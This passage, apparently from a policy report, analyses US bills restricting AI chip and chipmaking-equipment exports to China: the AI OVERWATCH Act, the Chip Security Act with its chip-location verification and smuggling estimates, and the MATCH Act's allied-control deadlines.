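| Yearly report on the Chinese military's use of AI | No | No | Yes |

### An H200 application from filing to decision

Suppose the June 2026 House text had become law, the administration had delivered its strategy, the freeze had ended, and Nvidia had applied in January to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company.

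BIS first works out which rules apply. The H200 is above the 4,800 threshold, so the bill covers it. It is below 21,000 and was on sale before 2026, so the ban does not apply. If the January rule is still in force, BIS and the other agencies then review the application under that rule, including its supply conditions and quantity cap.

By the end of February, the agencies want to approve the sale. The under secretary signs the certifications. Because Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services, he must also explain how the license conditions address that obligation. The two committees receive the file on March 2, and BIS cannot issue the license before April 1.

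A member who objects introduces a joint resolution on March 4. Without a fast-track procedure, it needs time on the House floor and probably 60 votes in the Senate. If it passes both chambers by March 18, which would be extraordinarily fast, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he vetoes it on the last day, around March 30, Congress has about two days to override him in both chambers. If Congress doesn't override him by then, BIS can issue the license. A later override would still make the resolution law, but Nvidia might already have shipped some of the chips.

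Under the Senate bill, the application would follow the same path until it reached Congress on March 2. The committees would then have 30 days to question officials, hold a hearing or complain in public, and BIS could issue the license on April 1. If the application reached Congress on July 15 instead, BIS would have to wait until September 13. BIS would have to refuse an application for Blackwells, so it would never reach Congress.

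### The January vote and the campaign against the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on January 21, 2026, a week after BIS published its H200 rule. Hill Heat's *Markup of H.R. 4368, to authorize the Caribbean Basin Security Initiative* (2026) lists H.R. 6875 with a substitute text that added the ban. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting "present". Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that at the same meeting, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill requiring a report on China's AI capabilities.

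Until that day, all of the bill's cosponsors were Republicans, according to the dated list in PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, joined on January 21. By mid-May the bill had 34 cosponsors, only four of them Democrats. The committee vote is better evidence of Democratic support than the cosponsor list. It is also better evidence than the Senate's approval of GAIN AI, because committee members voted on the chip bill itself.

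David Sacks, who had worked against GAIN AI, also publicly opposed this bill. He shared a social media post that described it as an attack on the president's authority and commented, "Correct."

A few days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted criticisms of the bill within two days. They included the activist Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who had managed Trump's 2020 campaign. Khawam describes posts that shared phrases and two that shared a typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several called it a Democratic bill that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. This was false, because a Republican chairman had written the bill and it let Congress object to a sale but not authorize one.

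It is not publicly known who organized the posts. The publication Model Republic, which Khawam cites, found that several accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm with a history of undisclosed paid political campaigns. It did not identify a client, but noted that Jensen Huang opposed the bill and that Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Mast blamed Huang, writing on X about "you and your paid minions" and offering to debate him anywhere. During the markup, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican who had cosponsored the bill, instead linked the influencers to foreign governments, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

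The campaign may have backfired. An unnamed source in the news story *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* said it had improved the bill's chances. That is one person's opinion, but the posts clearly did not turn the committee's Republicans against their chairman.

### Objections and replies

Opponents argued that the bill would intrude on the president's control of foreign affairs. The constitutional version of this argument is weak, because Congress delegated the power to control exports to the president. Khawam adds that no court has struck down the arms-sale review on constitutional grounds in 50 years. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress does not bypass him.

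Sponsors also presented the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes it as codifying security requirements in the H200 rule, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) as codifying the president's prohibition on the best chips. Both descriptions are partly right, since the bill uses the rule's threshold of 21,000 and the administration was not selling top Blackwells to China. But Sacks had good reason to see the bill as a constraint on the president. The rule sets only a presumption of denial for top Blackwells, and BIS could drop it. The bill would remove that option, cancel the H200 licenses the administration had granted, and ban new chips of H200 strength that the rule would let BIS consider.

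Delay was a practical concern for Nvidia and AMD. A thirty-day review is short for an order worth billions of dollars, but a Chinese buyer could not be sure that the sale would survive it, and the freeze could last much longer. The sponsors answered that sales to adversaries deserved the scrutiny and that the exemption for trusted companies would speed up exports elsewhere. The exemption would help American cloud companies more than it would help a chipmaker waiting for a Chinese order, though Nvidia would gain some sales from the cloud companies' foreign data centers.

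The largest disagreement was over the Chinese market. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for the US to push China toward making its own. Other opponents told Axios much the same and added that the chips on offer were not the most advanced. The ban would also cost American companies more with each new generation of chips, in a market that Khawam estimates at tens of billions of dollars.

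Supporters replied that China's chipmakers could not fill the gap for years. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, cites an estimate that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The January rule would allow far fewer chips. Khawam puts its limit at nearly 900,000, still about twice what he says Chinese factories were expected to produce that year, measured in H200 equivalents.

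China's conduct counts against the idea that sales would keep it dependent on American chips. Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 after Trump allowed its sale in 2025, paused their H200 orders, and later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring companies to buy Chinese chips too. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to develop its own. He had reasons to say so in public whatever Beijing intended. Still, a government that expected to rely on Nvidia would have little reason to make its companies buy domestic chips. The bill would have required the administration to state in its strategy whether China would cut its own chip production if it could buy American chips.

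Some supporters of export controls complained instead that the bill would still allow H200 sales. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the government should ban all AI chip exports to China, because it could not enforce conditions on chips once they were there. Khawam, by contrast, would have applied the notice and review to the best chips too, instead of banning them, so that an administration could quietly withdraw a sale after learning that Congress objected. That would work only with an administration that respected such objections, and he thinks the bill's drafters probably concluded that they could not count on one.

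## 2025 to March 2026: the Chip Security Act and tracking chips after export

The AI OVERWATCH Act dealt with the licenses BIS grants for sales to China, but some chips reach China without a license. A company in Malaysia or Singapore can buy Nvidia servers legally and then ship them to a Chinese buyer. On May 8, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, S. 1705, which would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export. A week later, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, with Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026.

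### How many chips smugglers have moved

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told lawmakers in 2025 that diversion was "a fact", Quartz reported. Jensen Huang has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. The public evidence supports Kessler, but estimates of the number of diverted chips vary widely.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a model with two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large quantities from server makers, and send some to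 China. The researchers ran the model many times, varying the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' reported stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H200, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a longer period. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and roughly three-quarters of what Khawam estimated the January 2026 rule would allow in H200s.

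Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, and got about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China, which it put at 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, roughly 200 to 12,000. After adjusting for buyers who did not use these sellers, it got about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results.

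The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented chips. One involves the server maker Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly could not account for tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS, so their similar figures for 2024 do not independently confirm each other.

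Customs data are a more independent source. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have to hide a shipment from Malaysian officials but can declare it in China, where selling the chips is legal. Trade figures can also differ because countries classify goods or record their origin differently.

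### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwell B200s.

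Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. The servers were made in the United States and traveled through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China, according to StratNews Global. Along the way, a logistics firm allegedly helped repackage them in unmarked boxes, according to the news report *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically traces $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there.

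The group allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to get through audits, removing labels and serial numbers from the real machines with hair dryers and putting them on the dummies. Sun helped set up dummies in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that were already in China, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

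Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

### What the bill required when Cotton introduced it

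The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers the AI chips that BIS already controls and computers that contain them. It identifies the chips by export control classification numbers 3A090 and 3A001.z, and the computers by 4A090 and 4A003.z. Unlike the AI OVERWATCH Act, it covers exports to every foreign country, including allies, because smugglers buy chips in places where the sale is legal.

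Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or a physical safeguard. It would have to use techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, which favored existing methods over any that would require a new chip design. The text of the House bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Bill Huizenga's office, set the same requirement and deadline.

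Commerce would also have 180 days to require reports from companies with a license or other authorization to export the chips. A company would have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was not at the location given in its application, that someone had diverted it to another user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to, including by disabling or faking the location check. A company exporting to a country for which BIS required no authorization would apparently have no duty to report.

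The bill would also require Commerce and the Defense Department to study for up to a year what other mechanisms chips should have to prevent tampering, verify what kind of work a chip is doing, and change how a smuggled chip functions, possibly by slowing or disabling it. For each method, they would have to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security weaknesses, and how much smugglers would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study.

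Cotton argued that better tracking would let the country "continue to expand access to U.S. technology" without harming national security, according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*. The bill asked Commerce to recommend changes to export controls for chips with approved mechanisms, but did not loosen any controls itself.

### How a chip can prove where it is

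AI chips can't find their location by satellite as phones do, because they have no satellite receivers and sit inside buildings where the signals are weak. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored in a protected part of the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. Advanced chips already have such private keys, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

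Suppose a company exports a chip to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and finds that the reply took 4 milliseconds.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The message went out and back in 4 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 2 milliseconds, or 600 kilometers, away. Light moves about a third more slowly through optical fiber, which would lower the limit to 400 kilometers. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or mainland China.

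If smugglers had taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and at least 26 through fiber. The smugglers could leave a computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place, but it wouldn't have the key, so it would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Delaying the reply would only make the chip look farther away.

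A slow reply does not prove that anyone has smuggled the chip. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network. Using more servers helps because each one sets its own limit on where the chip can be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes a system with a dozen or more servers.

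The servers also have to be close to the chips, especially when the chips are near China. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China, and the time the chip takes to sign the number could use up much of that.

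The method has other limits:

- It cannot find a chip that does not answer. Smugglers could keep a chip off the internet, and the exporter would know that it had gone silent but not where it was.
- It depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from anywhere.
- It does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent the chip in Johor over the internet, and the chip would still pass.
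- It would not cover chips that had left the United States before the requirement took effect, including those already in China.

### Inventory checks

The older method is to send someone to count the chips. The Super Micro case shows how this can fail, because an inspector who relies on labels and serial numbers can mistake a dummy for a real server. A dummy could not sign a random number with the real chip's key. A server checking these signatures can also test thousands of chips every day. Inspections require staff and travel, and smugglers have months between visits to move the chips.

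BIS has limited money for inspections. CNAS put BIS's annual enforcement budget at about $55 million and estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. CNAS recommended software-based location checks partly because they would show which chips were missing and which exporters had sold them.

Inspections do have advantages. They work in "air-gapped" data centers, which operators keep off the internet for security, and an inspector can question staff and look at customer records. An inspector could also have each chip produce a signature on the spot, which would prevent the label trick without relying on signal times.

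### How the House changed the bill

By July 2025 a House draft had softened Cotton's text. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days to impose the requirement. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The new wording allowed methods outside the chip, and the draft listed audits and certifications as acceptable, along with signal timing.

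The committee voted a week after the Super Micro indictment, which had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that it approved a substitute text 42 to 0. Two months earlier, two members of the committee had voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act.

The Chip Security Act was easier to support because it did not stop any legal sale. Its sponsors also linked it closely to White House policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would advance the plan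 by putting location verification into practice.

On June 28, 2026, Huizenga revised the text again to offer it as an amendment to the House defense bill. The table compares that text, which the House Rules Committee published, with Cotton's original.

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year, after a study and public comment |
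| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Methods | Any feasible software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Same, with audits, company attestations and signal timing listed as options |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Additional mechanisms after further study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
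| Waiver | None | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The June text would still have required Commerce to issue a rule, but the rule could have been weak. Commerce could have let companies rely on periodic audits like those the Super Micro defendants allegedly defeated. The text called for "reliable verification", which would have given critics grounds to object to poor audits, but it left the choice of methods to the secretary of commerce, who could also have set different requirements for different regions and companies.

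Some of the changes would have helped American cloud companies. A company headquartered in the United States could periodically attest that it still had all its chips, if it kept continuous control of them through operation, repair and disposal. That would suit a company such as Microsoft in its own foreign data centers, where theft is less likely than at an unknown reseller.

### Objections and replies

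The main technical objection was that a tracking system could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that attackers could use weaknesses in the location system to compromise the computers that depend on the chips. It also argued that smugglers could fool some tracking methods and that the location data would be hard to interpret. Nvidia said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

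Nvidia had some reason to worry about Cotton's original text, which required a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function and did not rule out a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replied that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features, but this is an overstatement. The June text says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or anything that seriously undermines cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban because it does not limit Commerce's powers under other laws.

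The signal-timing method only requires the chip to sign a number and send it back, using security features it already has, so it does not need a kill switch. New software that answers outside messages could still contain bugs, and a database showing the location of every exported AI chip would be valuable to spies and thieves. These risks depend on how companies build the system. Both versions of the bill would make Commerce study them, though Cotton's would require the first location checks before the study.

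The Foundation for American Innovation argued that signal timing is cheap and that companies have used it commercially for years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund added that Nvidia agrees it can verify location with software. Running the servers would probably cost less than the staff exporters would need to investigate chips that responded slowly or not at all. With hundreds of thousands of chips abroad, even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work. The June text required Commerce to analyze costs before choosing a method and barred it from interpreting the law as requiring new hardware.

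Foreign customers might also distrust chips that report their location at the US government's request, and some might buy from non-American suppliers instead. Supporters replied that companies, not the government, would do the checking, but both versions would also let Commerce verify a chip's location itself and keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. To limit the commercial damage, the June text required Commerce to adapt the rules to countries with strict data laws. It also allowed a waiver if the requirement put an undue burden on American competitiveness, but Commerce would first have to show that its other export powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips.

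## 2026: the MATCH Act and the machines that make chips

The GAIN AI Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act all dealt with finished chips, mainly those that American companies sell. China also makes its own AI chips, in factories that depend on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict those machines. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it in the House as H.R. 8170 on April 2, 2026. Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version, S. 4281, on April 13, with Republican Jim Risch of Idaho and Democrats Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer of New York.

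Both bills would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on their companies' machines itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 on April 22 to approve a milder version.

### Why the machines matter

Limits on American chips do less to slow China if Chinese factories can make up the difference. Khawam's figures imply that those factories would produce the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. China spent $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which was 39 percent of the main suppliers' revenue, according to House committee figures in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools "China can't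 make their own chips".

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, etching tools cut the pattern into the material, and deposition tools add thin films of new material. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

Lithography is the hardest of these steps to replace. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The next-best machines, called immersion machines, use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML dominates this market too, with Nikon of Japan as its only real competitor. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine. This is slower and ruins more chips, but Semiconductor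 Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has made processors for Huawei this way.

The main suppliers of etching and deposition tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill singled out a few of these tools, including cryogenic etchers and tools that make through-silicon vias. Cryogenic etchers chill the wafer to cut the very deep, narrow holes needed in memory chips with hundreds of layers. Through-silicon vias are the vertical connections between stacked chips, such as those in the fast memory beside an AI processor.

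### What existing rules already block

All three countries restrict what their companies can sell to China, but their rules differ. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to send American tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and Americans have also needed one to service equipment there. For processors, "advanced" means roughly the 16-nanometer generation or newer.

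These rules apply factory by factory. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* points out that a Chinese company could therefore buy a restricted tool for one of its older plants. No physical barrier would then prevent the company from using the tool to make better chips.

The Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell EUV machines to China. It began requiring licenses for the more advanced immersion machines in September 2023 and added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, a year later, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). The Dutch government can still grant these licenses and has no general ban on servicing machines already in China. Japan has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

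American toolmakers have complained about the differences for years. When Lam Research has to turn down an order from a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron may be free to take it.

### The tools and factories covered

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would restrict equipment in two ways. The first is a countrywide control, which would apply to covered tools whichever Chinese company wanted them. It would cover all immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etchers, through-silicon via tools and cobalt deposition tools, along with everything that already needed a license. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) added that the control would apply "regardless of overlay", the measure of how precisely a machine lines up one layer with the next. This would have removed the distinction in existing rules, which use overlay to separate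 the better immersion machines from the rest.

The Commerce and State departments would add any other tool that China could not make for itself. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool would count as a substitute only if leading chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use it and output could meet 75 percent of demand from all the countries of concern.

The second restriction would block factories that count as a "covered facility" from getting any item that the United States could bring under its export rules, however ordinary. Covered facilities would include all Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and every plant, old or new, belonging to SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. This would close the gap that lets a company buy tools for its older plants. The bill identifies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to the fiscal 2023 NDAA, in which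 Congress had already singled them out.

Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment would count as covered facilities too. They would lose access to foreign parts, which they need to build machines that compete with ASML's and Lam's. Factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt from the countrywide control as long as they stayed foreign-owned.

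### The deadline for allies

The Senate bill sets out the following schedule, counted from the day it becomes law:

- **Day 1:** US officials start talks with each allied country that makes covered tools.
- **Day 60:** They send Congress a list of the covered tools and factories.
- **Day 90:** They brief Congress on which countries have not adopted matching controls.
- **Day 150:** Commerce issues its rules for American tools, and officials certify whether each ally has matched them.

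Officials could extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward matching controls. If an ally did not match the controls, Commerce would have to put countrywide controls on the ally's tools, ban the ally's exports to covered facilities and refuse licenses to service equipment there. Commerce could lift these rules if the ally later adopted its own controls, but would have to restore the rules within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those controls.

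The Senate bill would make it easier for an administration to avoid a confrontation with allies. Under the House bill, Commerce would have to act unless officials certified that every ally had complied. Under the Senate bill, officials would first have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would "materially undermine" national security. A president who wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could delay that certification. Neither bill sets a deadline for Commerce to issue the rules on allied tools once they are required.

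### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

American export rules can apply to products outside the United States, even those a foreign company made in its own country. The main basis for this reach is the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, from making chips for Huawei.

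A second basis is American content. A foreign product normally falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent for goods going to China. The MATCH Act would allow Commerce to lower that share to anything above zero. The bill would also cover any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Engineers design nearly all chips with American software, so a single ordinary controller chip could bring a whole machine under US jurisdiction.

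ASML would have trouble arguing that its machines fall outside these tests, because its subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in San Diego for its DUV machines. The bill would also let Commerce restrict the parts instead of the machine, for example by forbidding Cymer to supply lasers for machines bound for China.

The United States cannot make a Dutch court enforce these rules. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Washington could instead fine a company that broke them, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML could not build its machines without American suppliers, so it would almost certainly comply. According to ChinaTalk, Washington had previously adopted stricter controls first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but the bill would limit that time.

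### Servicing and spare parts

A ban on new machines alone would leave China with the ones it already has, including about 343 ASML immersion machines, according to Huxiu. To make those machines less useful, the sponsors also included servicing in the bill. The bill defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether in person or online. The export restrictions also cover spare parts, since they apply to components as well as whole machines.

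An immersion machine must align each layer of a chip to within a few nanometers of the one below. Heat, vibration and wear gradually push the machine out of alignment, and its laser and optics degrade with use. Without maintenance, more chips come out faulty and the machine eventually stops. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, argues that DUV machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them, and that a cutoff could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

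ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. According to Huxiu, he argues that other technicians could take over the work, and that a cutoff would push China to build its own maintenance industry and would permanently end the West's influence. Neither he nor FDD Action is neutral. Chinese engineers could probably handle routine calibration and strip some machines for parts to keep others going. Replacing a worn-out laser or lens would be much harder, though Chinese factories could use the 150 days to stock up on spares. Under the bill, officials who wanted an extension would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

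### An ASML machine in Shanghai

Suppose SMIC bought an NXT:1980i in 2021 for a factory in Shanghai that makes 28-nanometer chips, which are too old to count as advanced under US rules. Before the bill, ASML's engineers visit to calibrate the machine, and they diagnose faults remotely. ASML may need a Dutch or American license for some replacement parts, but it can keep the machine running. SMIC can buy another one if the Dutch government grants a license.

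If Ricketts's bill became law on January 1, 2027, US officials would list the factory by March 2. The age of its chips would not matter, because SMIC owns the factory. The officials would ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from supplying or servicing it.

If the Dutch agree by May 31, they deny ASML's license applications themselves. If they don't agree, US officials certify that the talks have failed, though they can wait until August 29 if the Dutch are close to agreeing. After the certification, Commerce writes its own rules. ASML then can't send parts, and it needs an American license for every visit, remote diagnosis and software update. Commerce has to deny those license applications.

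SMIC loses ASML's help whatever the outcome of the talks, which mostly determine which government cuts it off. SMIC would keep the machine, because the bill would not require SMIC to return it or ASML to disable it. But SMIC would have to rely on its own technicians and the parts it had stored.

### What the House committee changed

Baumgartner rewrote his bill before the committee voted. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters on April 16, cited an expert who called the original a "runaway train" because it added new restrictions as well as making allies match American controls. Some of the new restrictions covered sales to anywhere in China, and others covered sales to particular Chinese companies. The table compares the bills as introduced with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text the committee started from.

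| | As introduced, April 2026 | House committee's base text |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | Countrywide control | Countrywide control |
| Cryogenic etchers | Countrywide control | No automatic countrywide control |
| Named chipmakers | All plants of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | Plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that US rules already restrict |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
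| License applications for new tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| License applications for servicing | Denial | No set policy |
| Expiration | After five years (House), none (Senate) | After five years |

The committee adopted another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June, Baumgartner offered a similar text as an amendment to the House defense bill. That version, which the House Rules Committee published, kept the 240 days and required US officials to consult allies when deciding which tools and factories to cover.

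For the machine in Shanghai, the change to servicing would matter most. ASML would still need a license to work on it, because the countrywide control covers servicing immersion machines anywhere in China, but Commerce could grant one. The effect would depend on the administration, as it does under the January rule on the H200.

### The sponsors and the American toolmakers

In a press release supporting the bill, Ricketts called existing controls a "patchwork" that China gets around with front companies, and said that American rules were stricter than those of allies, which "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Kim stressed diplomacy, and the Senate bill describes an agreement with allies as the best way to align controls.

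American toolmakers agreed with Ricketts about unequal treatment, but not necessarily with every restriction in the bill. Equal treatment would help Lam Research if Tokyo Electron lost the Chinese orders that Lam already had to refuse. A countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers would have ended sales that both companies could still make. Freifeld found that the first version had alarmed the industry in the United States and abroad.

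The Senate bill could also have put American companies at a temporary disadvantage, because Commerce would have had to issue its rules for American tools by day 150 even if it gave an ally 90 more days. The committee's text addressed this by barring Commerce from using an extension in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership over allied competitors. It also stated that nothing in the bill directed officials to impose controls on American companies if allies did not match those controls in practice.

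### ASML's objections

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cites Reuters. *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported that he hoped American politicians would come to see the proposal as a bad idea after the midterm elections. ASML had a financial interest, since it expected China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 sales.

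Dassen is probably right that a ban would send more money to Chinese toolmakers, because factories would have few other places to buy. To counter this, the sponsors' bill would also cut those toolmakers off from foreign components. China was already trying to replace ASML before anyone proposed the MATCH Act. The original House bill listed ten Chinese equipment companies that Congress considered crucial to this effort, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines. ASML's statements do not establish how much faster China would move under a ban, or whether that would outweigh the years it spent without new machines.

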